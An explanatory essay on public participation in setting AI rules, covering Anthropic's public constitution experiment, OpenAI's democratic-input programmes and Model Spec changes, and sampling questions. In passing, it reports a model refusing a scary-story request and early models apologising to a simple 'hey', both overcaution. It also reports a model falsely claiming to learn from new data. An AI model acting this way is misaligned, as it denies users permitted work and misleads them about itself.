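Other statements failed because the groups disagreed on them, including the seed statement that favoured individual liberty over collective welfare and one that favoured the opposite. The final constitution also has no counterpart to the seed statements on free speech, historical injustice or the needs of marginalised communities. A constitution selected in this way contains what nearly everyone accepts, so it gives a model little guidance on the questions that divide people. A developer still has to decide how the model will answer those questions.

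Huang and colleagues are more optimistic about the level of agreement and suggest that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides. They measured division on a scale from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when equal numbers agree and disagree. The median statement scored 0.25, which could mean that 85% agreed, 10% disagreed and 5% passed.

But broad agreement is normal on Polis. Across the exercises in *It Takes Three to Converse*, about 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Many of the chatbot rules, such as "The AI should be kind", were also hard to oppose.

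The researchers then merged similar statements. Three people did this separately and settled their differences by discussion. For example, six statements about harm became three:

- The AI should discourage self-harm and not show users how to harm themselves.
- It should not encourage users to hurt themselves or others.
- It should not be harmful or cause harm to anyone.

Merging repeated ideas affects training because Constitutional AI picks principles at random, so an idea that appears in six principles influences more comparisons than an idea that appears in one. The researchers worried that some participants had repeated an idea only because they hadn't seen the earlier suggestion. But repetition can also show what people care about most, and in their announcement Huang and colleagues say they aren't sure merging was the right choice. They left the repetition in Anthropic's constitution,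 where the word "harmless" appears six times, so the two documents differed in emphasis as well as content.

Finally, the researchers reworded each rule as an instruction for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This changed most rules only slightly, but it weakened prohibitions. Participants had said that an AI should never control, rule or lead humans. Under the reworded rule, the AI judge only had to choose the response "least likely" to do so, even if both were unacceptable.

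The result was a constitution of 75 principles. Some are specific, such as a preference for answers accessible to people with disabilities. Others, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most acceptable", would hardly help an AI judge to choose.

### Two models that differed only in their constitution

The researchers estimated that the public constitution and Anthropic's constitution shared about half of their concepts. Part of this overlap came from the researchers, since at least five of the public principles closely follow seed statements inspired by Anthropic's constitution.

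The public constitution placed more weight on objectivity and accessibility than Anthropic's did, and it described good behaviour more often than bad. For example, it had a principle about giving creative answers, which Anthropic's did not. Only Anthropic's had principles about avoiding medical advice and preferring answers that would be unobjectionable if shared with children.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, both the size of Claude Instant, a smaller Anthropic model of the time. Everything else was the same, including the initial training data, the human ratings of helpfulness, the prompts and the number of training steps. They then gave both models a set of standard tests:

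| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge and language understanding) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| BBQ (social bias) | Lower bias in all nine categories | Higher bias in all nine categories |

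The first two results show that training on rules from the public didn't make the model less capable. A loss of capability would have been a serious objection to public input, so it was worth testing for, but the result isn't very surprising. A model gets most of its knowledge and mathematical ability from its initial training, which the two models shared. They were also trained on the same human ratings of helpfulness, so it makes sense that people found them about equally helpful.

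For the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose the better answer at each turn, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Elo scores turn these choices into ratings, using the same formula as a reward model. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being chosen, and a 22-point lead means being chosen about 53% of the time.

The direction of this small harmlessness difference isn't entirely clear. The paper's table labels the measure "harmfulness", which would make the higher-scoring Anthropic model worse. The text labels it "harmlessness", which would make that model better, but then concludes that people found it slightly more *helpful*. "Harmlessness" is probably right, because the text describes fitting the scores to how often each model won on that quality. People would hardly have noticed the difference under either label, and the paper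 describes it as only just statistically significant, while the earlier announcement reports no significant difference.

The clearest benefit was lower bias, as measured by BBQ, a set of questions that the accompanying text doesn't contain enough information to answer. For example, a passage might mention two people, followed by a question about which of them is bad with computers. A biased model picks the one who fits a stereotype, such as the older person, instead of answering that there is no way to tell. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias than the other model in every category, especially disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle about people with disabilities explains part of the difference.

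Another possible explanation is that the public model was more inclined to decline to answer. Declining is the right response when a question has no answer, so a cautious model would score well on BBQ even without a better understanding of disability. The researchers also trained only one model on each constitution, so the experiment doesn't show how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

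OpinionQA, a test of political opinions, gives some support to this explanation. It measures how closely a model's answers to survey questions match those of different groups of Americans. The public model matched every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of its principles on impartiality.

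So a model trained on the public's rules matched public opinion a little less closely. This may not be a failure, because people may want a chatbot to stay out of politics rather than agree with them, and the voters did choose several rules about balance. Similarity to public opinion is therefore a poor measure of whether a model behaves as the public wants.

The experiment supports the conclusion that a developer can turn public votes into a working constitution and train a model on it without reducing the model's ability, and that the model's behaviour will change somewhat. Some interpretations go further. CIP called the outcome a success, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, treats the public model's equal or better performance as pointing towards a more democratic kind of alignment.

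### Did the model follow the public's rules?

The researchers didn't measure how closely the model followed particular principles in its constitution, and none of the standard tests checks this. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that no one had yet investigated how closely models follow specific principles.

Huang and colleagues compared the models' answers to prompts they had written to bring out differences. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained that the landing was real, while the other answered that it had no view on such controversial claims. Asked whether to ban dogfights, the public model answered that they should be banned because they are cruel, while the other declined to give advice. The public model was plainly more useful in these cases.

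Other answers are less encouraging. The researchers asked both models whether they agreed with a principle from the public constitution against giving information without high confidence in it. The public model replied that accuracy should be a high priority, which the researchers counted as agreement. But it then added that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence could limit transparency, which is an argument against the principle. A model that endorses a rule when asked also may not follow it in ordinary conversation.

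Some of the public's rules conflicted. One principle favoured the "least scary" response, but the constitution also favoured creative and helpful answers. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote one about a girl alone at home who hears a strange noise. Probably few of the people who voted against scary chatbots meant to rule out scary stories.

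Another principle favoured answers that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked if it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed that it became smarter as it received more data. The other model replied more accurately that its knowledge didn't change with new experiences. The public constitution contains several principles about telling the truth, but they didn't prevent the public model's answer.

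The training method has no step that resolves such conflicts. Each comparison uses one principle, so an AI judge may reward the less scary answer in one case and the more creative one in the next. The reward model learns some mixture of the two. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left these trade-offs to the model, and that choosing between conflicting principles will need much more human input.

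If participants had seen and discussed the refused ghost story, they could have said whether "least scary" was about threats from the chatbot or about fiction. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour, as STELA did, and letting them deliberate as well as vote. Training a model on the resulting rules would test paid dialogue better than either project did.

The researchers also made some training decisions without public input. The first versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for having been inappropriate and harmful. The training data put too much weight on harmlessness, and the researchers reduced that weight after people evaluated the results. The weighting mattered more than they had expected, although neither constitution mentions it.

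They also used the same prompts for both models, which they now think was probably a mistake. Some of the public's principles were probably irrelevant to many of those prompts. For example, a preference for creative answers has little effect when the prompt is an attempt to get dangerous instructions. Prompts better suited to the public constitution might have produced a larger difference between the models.

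Other groups would have struggled to repeat the experiment at the time. The researchers doubted that they could have trained the models without close help from the developers of Constitutional AI.

### Later constitutions in Switzerland and Denmark

In a later Swiss project, the Apertus language models, the developers wrote the principles first and consulted the public afterwards. *Apertus* (2025) describes their Swiss AI Charter, which has 11 articles and draws on Swiss and global constitutional norms. The developers asked 163 Swiss residents whether they agreed with the articles, and concluded that they captured shared Swiss values. They then gave the charter to an AI judge for use in training on controversial topics.

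This takes much less work than moderating and merging hundreds of statements, and the developers can make sure that the principles are clear and consistent. The survey can also reveal articles that people reject, but it is less suited to finding what is missing. The American participants added a rule about access for people with disabilities, which was neither among the seed statements nor a specific principle in Anthropic's constitution. A survey about Anthropic's existing principles might have found high agreement without anyone raising the subject. The Swiss AI Initiative, which developed the models, plans to open the charter to wider participation.

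In Denmark, Beltoft and colleagues propose a national AI constitution that would keep the disagreements that group-aware consensus filters out. A committee of citizens and developers would give each provision one of three labels. "Settled" provisions have no serious opposition. "Underdetermined" provisions deliberately leave a question open, for example when the laws of different countries conflict. "Contested" provisions contain a main version and one or more minority versions, all with equal standing in the document.

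A disagreement would count as contested only if it persisted after informed discussion, belonged to an identifiable group rather than scattered individuals, and concerned values rather than facts. A model could then present the competing positions, use the main version unless an organisation chose a minority one, or refer the matter to a person. The American seed statements on liberty and collective welfare are obvious candidates. But votes alone wouldn't be enough to label them contested, because nobody would know whether the disagreement would persist after informed discussion.

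Beltoft and colleagues have tested the proposal only in a computer simulation, without real citizens or a trained model. The simulation had 1,000 citizens, some of them malicious. In each of 100 rounds, some citizens proposed rules or disputed existing ones, and a committee of 25 developers and 25 randomly chosen citizens voted on them. The researchers counted a run as successful if at least 90% of the adopted rules were harmless, and required 95% of runs to succeed.

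The process met this standard with up to 55% malicious citizens when they proposed harmful rules, and up to 80% when they flooded the committee with false disputes. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that no developer is malicious. Honest members mistakenly accept a harmful rule 15% of the time, and malicious members vote for it 95% of the time. If all 25 citizens on the committee are malicious, a harmful rule can expect this many votes:

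25 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.15 = 27.5

A harmful rule needs 25 votes to pass. If developers hold 38 of the 50 seats, the expected number of votes for it falls to about 17, and harmful rules almost never pass. In the simulation, too, reserving three-quarters of the seats for developers kept the constitution almost free of harmful rules, however many citizens were malicious. But citizens could then never outvote the developers, and Beltoft and colleagues accept that this reduces the citizens' power. The simulation also can't show what would happen if the developers pursued their own interests.

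Even with no malicious citizens, the simulated committee could not keep up with its work. It could review 20 items per round, but citizens submitted 20 new proposals per round as well as disputes about old ones. It finished with an average of 465 items waiting, and only 77% of harmless proposals made it into the constitution. CIP, by contrast, had to sort its 1,127 statements only once. An organisation that wanted to keep a public constitution up to date would have to pay for that work indefinitely or leave many of the public's suggestions unread.

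## Does public input change what AI companies tell their models to do?

Anthropic trained a model on the public's rules as an experiment. A harder test is whether public input changes the chatbots that companies sell. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has asked the public several times since 2023 how its models should behave, and has published some of what it did with the answers.

### Ten experiments in democratic input

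In May 2023, OpenAI invited proposals for democratic ways to decide how AI systems should behave. It received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, and a committee of its own staff and outside experts chose ten teams, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Each team received $100,000. The table draws mainly on descriptions by Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*

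| Project | What the team tried |
|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | Guiding a model by a collection of cases instead of principles |
| Collective Dialogues | Writing a policy through online discussions and votes, with AI help |
| Deliberation at Scale | Small-group video calls with AI assistance |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | The interviews that produced the moral graph |
| Aligned | Looking for guidelines that opposing groups both support |
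| Generative Social Choice | Condensing free-text opinions into a short list that represents their range |
| Inclusive.AI | Chatbot-moderated discussion and several voting methods, for underserved communities |
| Making AI Transparent and Accountable | Online focus groups with an AI moderator and in-person ones with a human |
| Recursive Public | Repeated rounds of discussion, with AI grouping similar statements |
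| Ubuntu-AI | A platform that compensates African artists whose work helps train AI |

Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. OpenAI concluded that a good process should capture the values people seldom change, but also be repeated often enough to detect when their views do change. However, a change of mind is hard to tell from ordinary inconsistency. When Park and colleagues surveyed the same people twice, only two weeks apart, they gave different answers to about a fifth of the questions.

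Majority voting was also a problem. In every Collective Dialogues session, a few people felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and the majority outvoted them. The team's process looked for guidelines with support across political divides, but that doesn't help a minority whose members may belong to any party. All the guidelines written with American participants, including one on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans.

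Recruitment also affected the results. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more likely to approve of how models behaved. In the Philippines, the team from the news organisation Rappler struggled to transcribe its focus groups because speech recognition worked poorly in Tagalog and other local languages.

Two teams found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. OpenAI announced that it would set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to steer its models.

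### What the projects took for granted

Moats and Ganguly read OpenAI's call for proposals and the teams' reports, and interviewed or corresponded with members of six teams. They admired the variety of methods but identified six assumptions that most of the projects shared:

- Participation has to work at a large scale.
- It concerns one general-purpose model.
- One procedure can suit different people and topics.
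- The aim is to extract abstract principles.
- People should reach consensus on those principles.
- Participants should be representative of the public.

The call encouraged several of these. It required experiments with at least 500 people, favoured online methods over in-person meetings, and described a hypothetical system based on Polis. Most teams then built a variation of it.

Moats and Ganguly argue that no procedure is neutral, because each one makes some kinds of contribution easier than others. British public hearings on nuclear power in the 1970s required certain kinds of evidence, which sidelined activists who wanted to argue about economics instead of safety. Similarly, someone who objects to how a company got its training data can't easily raise that objection in a vote on how its chatbot should answer questions.

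An exercise that the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran in June 2023 gives some support to this criticism. *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted statements about what would make AI safe for the public. They put oversight and good governance ahead of any particular risk, and their top-ranked statement was about avoiding overreliance on systems that even researchers don't fully understand. They also wanted regulation, a demand that a company can't meet by rewriting its chatbot's instructions.

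OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience" for this exercise, which meant attending a roundtable, considering the results, and responding to them. Six participants came to the roundtable. The agreement did not require OpenAI to change what it did.

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) sorts participation in AI into four levels: consultation, where a developer asks for preferences; inclusion; collaboration; and ownership, where the people affected shape the whole design. Projects that collect rules from the public reach the second level, inclusion, in their aims and choice of participants, but the stakes are low. People can propose and vote on rules, although the effect on the model is "neither guaranteed nor transparent". They have little say over whether a company builds the model at all or what other data it uses.

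Suresh and colleagues think public participation in general-purpose models can improve only so far, a limit they call the participatory ceiling. These models have no definite use or community of users, so nobody can work out who should have a say or what harms to discuss. The researchers recommend giving people more power over narrower systems. For instance, patients and clinicians could help set standards for AI in reproductive health, and then shape a chatbot that answers questions about fertility.

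One of the grant projects, Ubuntu-AI, already worked this way. Its team developed an image generator in conversation with African artists, designed so that users could trace each image to the artists whose work contributed to it. Moats and Ganguly use the project to argue that participation doesn't have to be about AI in general, and they conclude that participation shouldn't happen through AI companies alone. They also accept that a company with a profit motive might not be free to offer anything more radical.

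### The collective alignment study

OpenAI sets out the rules for its models in the Model Spec, a public description of intended behaviour that it first published in 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published with the February 2025 update, mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, gives the fullest account of how public opinion could change the Spec.

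The researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. They didn't read the Spec itself. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion, and each prompt came with four possible answers. A model generated three to reflect different realistic opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o supplied the fourth. Participants ranked the answers, explained their ranking, scored a set of ready-made criteria and could add their own.

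Like the Community Alignment dataset, the study offered people answers that expressed different values and recorded people's reasons for their choices. Participants again worked alone, and nobody asked them follow-up questions.

To learn how the same answers would rank under the Spec, the researchers built a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model instructed to rank them by applying the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of acceptable speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

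If the 80% figure counts pairs of answers, the ranker agreed with a typical participant on nearly five of the six pairs that four answers make, while a random order would match on three on average. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker, GPT-5 Thinking, had earlier been trained partly on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would have helped to separate the two.

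### From disagreement to proposed rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the largest disagreements into changes to the Spec.

The first was fully automated. A reasoning model read the rankings and explanations from cases where participants and the ranker disagreed, then proposed new wording. The ranker applied the new wording to the same answers, and the system kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The researchers gave the model large batches of conversations to help it spot broad patterns, and single conversations to let it consider subtle points. The two approaches produced substantially overlapping proposals.

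In the second method, a researcher read participants' preferences as a whole and drafted changes. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or had no bearing on each change. This took more work and wouldn't be practical with many more participants, but it caught things the automated method missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to take account of indirect signs of suicidal intent.

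The two methods also test proposals against different evidence. The automated method tests whether new wording makes a particular model produce the right rankings, so the best wording may change when OpenAI replaces that model. In the researcher-led method, researchers check whether people's reasons support the idea behind the rule, which is closer to what a reader of the Spec would want to know. Neither method includes asking the participants about the proposals, and OpenAI concedes that only going back to them would show whether they support a general rule and its effects.

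OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against the company's safety policy, product changes already in progress, and risks the survey couldn't detect, such as whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. They also considered whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, which override those below them.

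### One clarification and two refusals

OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, gives the text of one adopted change and the two main refusals. The AI site LLMBase reports the same three decisions.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad or unspecified audience is allowed, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | The earlier wording was ambiguous |
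| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | It could enable individualised political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It fits OpenAI's stated intentions, but safeguards need more research and product work |

The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. A reader could take "general" to exclude a speech supporting a named candidate. The new wording keeps the ban on manipulation and makes clear that such a speech is allowed if it addresses the public at large.

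The change made an existing rule easier to apply, while the two proposals OpenAI refused would have let its models do things they didn't do at the time. OpenAI already agreed in principle with the participants about erotica, so if it later relaxes that rule, that won't be good evidence that the public persuaded it.

The refusal on political content is the most informative of the three because here many participants wanted something that OpenAI opposed. OpenAI had a reasonable argument. Participants judged one answer at a time, and preferring a well-targeted leaflet to a bland one doesn't mean approving of a million leaflets, each written for a different voter. OpenAI lists among the study's limitations that participants had no chance to weigh that danger. It gives the similar example of people judging erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot.

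But the same limitation means nobody knows what participants would have said if they had heard OpenAI's argument. They might have accepted it, or suggested a compromise, such as letting a small charity write to its own members. Moderated discussions are good at finding this out, and holding a few on the two proposals OpenAI was about to refuse would have cost little.

OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals. It accepts that it may have misinterpreted what they meant, and that people may not see a process with many automated steps as legitimate, because those steps are hard to interpret.

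### Criteria in the participants' own words

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published a second analysis of the same survey and tested it with a new round of participants. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the criteria that participants had scored and written. For each prompt, people had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. After removing unusable entries such as "I like this", the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

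The criteria were released in two versions. The full version keeps every usable criterion, including those that conflict. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict with each other.

One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants wanted the model to warn about the legal risks and reject the stereotype, and both points are in the core version. The full version also contains two separate demands, one for "a clear moral objection" to discrimination and one for a neutral tone that doesn't scold the user. Both had positive ratings, but neither is in the core version. A developer who trained a model on the core criteria would not see that people disagreed about whether the model should moralise.

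To score an answer against the full version, the researchers add up the contributions of the criteria it satisfies and divide by the highest total an answer could achieve. Each criterion contributes:

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The fourth root keeps popular criteria from dominating. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 also contributes 10 × 1 = 10. Participants never saw each other's criteria, so nobody else could rate it. The formula therefore gives surprisingly large weight to one person's strong preference.

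The researchers tested the scores by having 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs. Written criteria can therefore capture much of what a group wants on average, but they are a poor guide to what any one member wants.

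Hitzig and colleagues offer the data as a tool for measuring the gap between how models behave and how different people want them to behave. They stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. This makes the data useful to outsiders, who can check OpenAI's models against the criteria, but it also means OpenAI made no promise to follow them.

### The rulebooks of 2026

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) states that public feedback has led to many changes to the Spec since its first version. The feedback came through forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Public feedback is one of four regular causes of revision, alongside problems that staff notice, changes in safety policy, and new products or abilities. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group from across the company approves the final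 text.

OpenAI's reorganised Model Spec of October 2026 has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models are becoming smarter and taking more consequential actions, so they need to understand human values in situations their instructions don't cover. The stated reason is therefore a change in the technology rather than a public request, though participants may still have influenced individual passages. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and that developers and users direct the model within them.

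Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines and essentially the same order of authority. But OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. This guidance was near the bottom of the hierarchy, where OpenAI had been most willing to take public advice, so the revision may have left less for the public to influence.

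It is unclear whether public input shaped Anthropic's January 2026 constitution. The document makes balance on controversial topics a default, which the 2023 voters had asked for. But Anthropic could have reached the same rule through user complaints, its own research or commercial caution. Only a record linking the passage to the vote could settle the question.

Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, argues that once a company publishes its intentions for a model in a constitution, the public can tell whether the model's odd behaviour is a mistake or a choice, criticise the choice, and decide which AI to use. Carlsmith helped to write Claude's constitution but was speaking in a personal capacity. That constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline models, so the public can't use it to judge every model the company has.

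### Advice without power

The best argument for advisory input is that it obliges a company to explain its decisions. Because OpenAI gave its reason for refusing tailored political content, critics can dispute how likely mass targeting is or propose a narrower exception. OpenAI also released the survey data, so critics can check whether it interpreted the participants' answers fairly. A company also has good reasons to keep the final decision over a survey like this one. If the rankings had been binding, about 1,000 people who had never discussed the dangers might have put everyone else at risk of personalised propaganda.

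Critics reply that a company can gain a reputation for listening without giving anything up. Suresh and colleagues cite earlier research on "participation-washing", in which powerful organisations co-opt public involvement for their own ends. In the 2025 study, OpenAI chose the prompts, trained the model that interpreted the Spec, and decided which proposals to accept. That control is a bigger problem than OpenAI's worry that automation makes the process seem less legitimate. Even if researchers had read every comment by hand, OpenAI would still have controlled the questions and the outcome.

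Others want these decisions made outside AI companies. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to decide how much harm the world should accept in return for AI's benefits, and calls for representative, transparent and accountable governance. Landemore (2026), whom OpenAI had thanked in its review of the 2023 grants, proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, point out that in the United States, a law dictating the contents of a company's AI constitution would also run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. For now, much depends on what companies voluntarily agree to do.

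The critics are right about legitimacy, because OpenAI can fairly claim to have consulted people but not that they chose its rules. Public input has made at least one of those rules clearer, which is a modest gain, but none of the decisions described here shows OpenAI adopting a rule it had opposed.

A company could share some power over its models' behaviour without handing over its safety policy. OpenAI's Model Spec separates hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, which users can change. A mistaken default on how to present a political dispute, for example, does limited damage because a user can ask for something else. OpenAI could promise to adopt whatever default a well-run public discussion recommends, or to publish its reasons for refusing and put them to the same participants before making a final decision. An independent organisation would need to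 choose the questions, because a company that chose them could leave out the awkward ones.

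## Whom do the participants stand for?

Organisers of public discussions often describe their participants as representative, a word people use for at least three different aims. One is to match a population, so that participants' views are a fair estimate of everyone's. Another is to hear from the people an AI system affects most, who may be a small part of the population. A third is to give everyone a fair chance of selection, as with a jury.

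| Aim | Usual method | What organisers can claim | What they can't claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a population | Quota panel: volunteers whose mix of ages, regions and so on matches the census | The results roughly estimate what the population thinks | That volunteers match the population on traits nobody recorded, such as interest in AI |
| Hear those most affected | Purposive sample: people recruited because they belong to a group of interest | Some members of the group have these concerns, for these reasons | How common the concerns are |
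| Give everyone a fair chance | Lottery: invitations to people drawn at random from a list | Everyone on the list had the same chance of an invitation | That people who accepted resemble people who declined |

Anthropic's public vote used a quota panel, and STELA used purposive samples. Citizens' assemblies usually choose participants by lottery, which advocates support for more than its fairness. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* summarises their argument that a large and diverse enough group of randomly chosen citizens can represent the public, draw on its varied knowledge to find better solutions, and avoid the polarisation of ordinary politics.

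However, people still decide whether to accept the invitation. Suppose organisers write to 10,000 people, half of them graduates, and 6% of the graduates and 2% of the others accept. That gives 300 graduate volunteers and 100 others. If the organisers drew 40 names at random, they would get about 30 graduates and 10 non-graduates. They could restore the balance by drawing 20 from each group, but then a graduate volunteer would have a 1 in 15 chance of a place and a non-graduate a 1 in 5 chance. They have to choose between matching the population and giving every volunteer the same chance.

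### What sample size can and can't fix

When selection is random, organisers can calculate how far off a result is likely to be. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people holds a view, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95 in 100 such samples would give a figure within this margin of the true one. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, so *p* = 0.5 is the cautious assumption. For 44 people, the number in STELA, the margin is about 15 percentage points. It is 3 points for 1,000 people, roughly the number in Anthropic's public vote, and 1.8 points for 3,000, the size of each national sample in Community Alignment. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The size of the population hardly matters, so 1,000 people would do about as well for the United States as for Switzerland.

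A 3-point margin of error is the best case for Anthropic's vote, because the panel was filled by quota rather than at random and left out people who hadn't been following AI.

The 15-point margin of error has no meaning for STELA. A margin of error describes how much results would vary if researchers repeated a random draw from a population, and Bergman and colleagues didn't choose their participants at random. They recruited members of four communities, which together don't make up the American public. Recruiting 4,400 people the same way wouldn't have given them a margin of error either.

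A purposive sample is better for finding out whether a concern exists. If a fifth of a community has a concern, the chance that at least one of 11 members has it is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or 91%. If only one member in 20 has it, the chance falls to 43%. These figures are rough because they treat the 11 as a random draw from the community, and people don't always voice a concern in front of a group. Still, they suggest that a few small sessions can uncover most of a community's common concerns, but can't rank them.

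A national sample is often worse than a community dialogue at representing a small community's views. A community that makes up 2% of the population would have about 20 members in a sample of 1,000. The margin of error for their views would be 22 percentage points, and their votes would barely affect the total.

A larger sample does not correct a skewed one either. Suppose half of all adults want chatbots to stay out of a certain subject, but only 40% of people who join online panels do, because they are more comfortable with AI. A survey of 50 panel members would typically find 40% support with a margin of 14 points, a range that includes the true figure. A survey of 5,000 would find 40% with a margin of 1.4 points, and would seem to rule out the true figure. Even a survey of every panel member would be wrong by 10 points, which is the standard error, or typical error, of a random sample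 of 25 people.

Organisers can give more weight to participants from underrepresented groups, but this corrects only for traits they have recorded. Counting each older participant twice, for example, assumes that older people on an online panel think like older people who have never joined one.

### PRISM

A dataset collected in late 2023 can show how much the choice of participants matters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38, through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Everyone completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI, and 1,396 then talked to chatbots.

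The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two on any topic, two on something related to their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Every rating is linked to a pseudonymous profile, so other researchers can check whose preferences they are using.

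Participants' backgrounds made some difference to what they discussed. Older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. But people with different backgrounds also asked some of the same questions. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked versions of "Does God exist?" The researchers found that people disagreed about the answers even when the question was the same.

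The ranking of the models also depended on who rated them. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants born in Asia than overall, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among those born in Africa. These results are weak evidence of differences between continents, because only 60 participants were born in Asia and 91 of the 118 born in Africa came from South Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the top ten models reliably.

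PRISM also shows how hard it is to fill quotas. The researchers bought samples from Prolific meant to match the British and American populations by age, ethnicity and gender. When places took too long to fill, Prolific gave them to people from other groups, and the American sample ended up with too many White and middle-aged people.

The researchers then tried to rebalance both samples by leaving some participants out. They couldn't match the right proportions exactly, because that would have required 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24, and they had no Asian women aged 45 to 54. They also left out non-binary participants, because the census data didn't include them. This left 243 people in the British sample, with still too few over 65, and 230 in the American sample, with still too many White people. Kirk and colleagues point out that a smaller sample is also less likely to match the population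 on traits they hadn't balanced, such as income or politics.

### When a panel chooses for everyone

Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone else. Ideally, they would have trained a separate model on each group's feedback. As this was beyond the scope of their study, they simulated the choice with the ratings they already had:

1. They drew a panel of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the American sample. They also drew panels of 100 made up only of men, only of White people or only of people aged 45 and over.
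2. They found the model with the highest average rating among the panel's members.
3. They treated this model as if everyone had to use it, and calculated how highly the whole sample rated it. They did the same for people who weren't men, people who weren't White, and people under 45.
4. They repeated the draw many times for each kind of panel and compared the results.

Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the sample as a whole liked less. Panels drawn from one group also tended to make choices that left other people worse off. Male panels, for instance, made worse choices for the whole sample than mixed panels of the same size.

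More surprisingly, White panels made choices that were slightly better for the whole sample than those of mixed panels, but worse for people who weren't White. A developer who checked only average satisfaction could easily miss this. If three-quarters of a population gain one point on the rating scale and the rest lose two, the average still rises by a quarter of a point.

No model came close to pleasing everyone. American participants chose the most popular model 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others picked at random. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but they still preferred one of the other three most of the time. The share who would have chosen it from all 21 models can only be lower.

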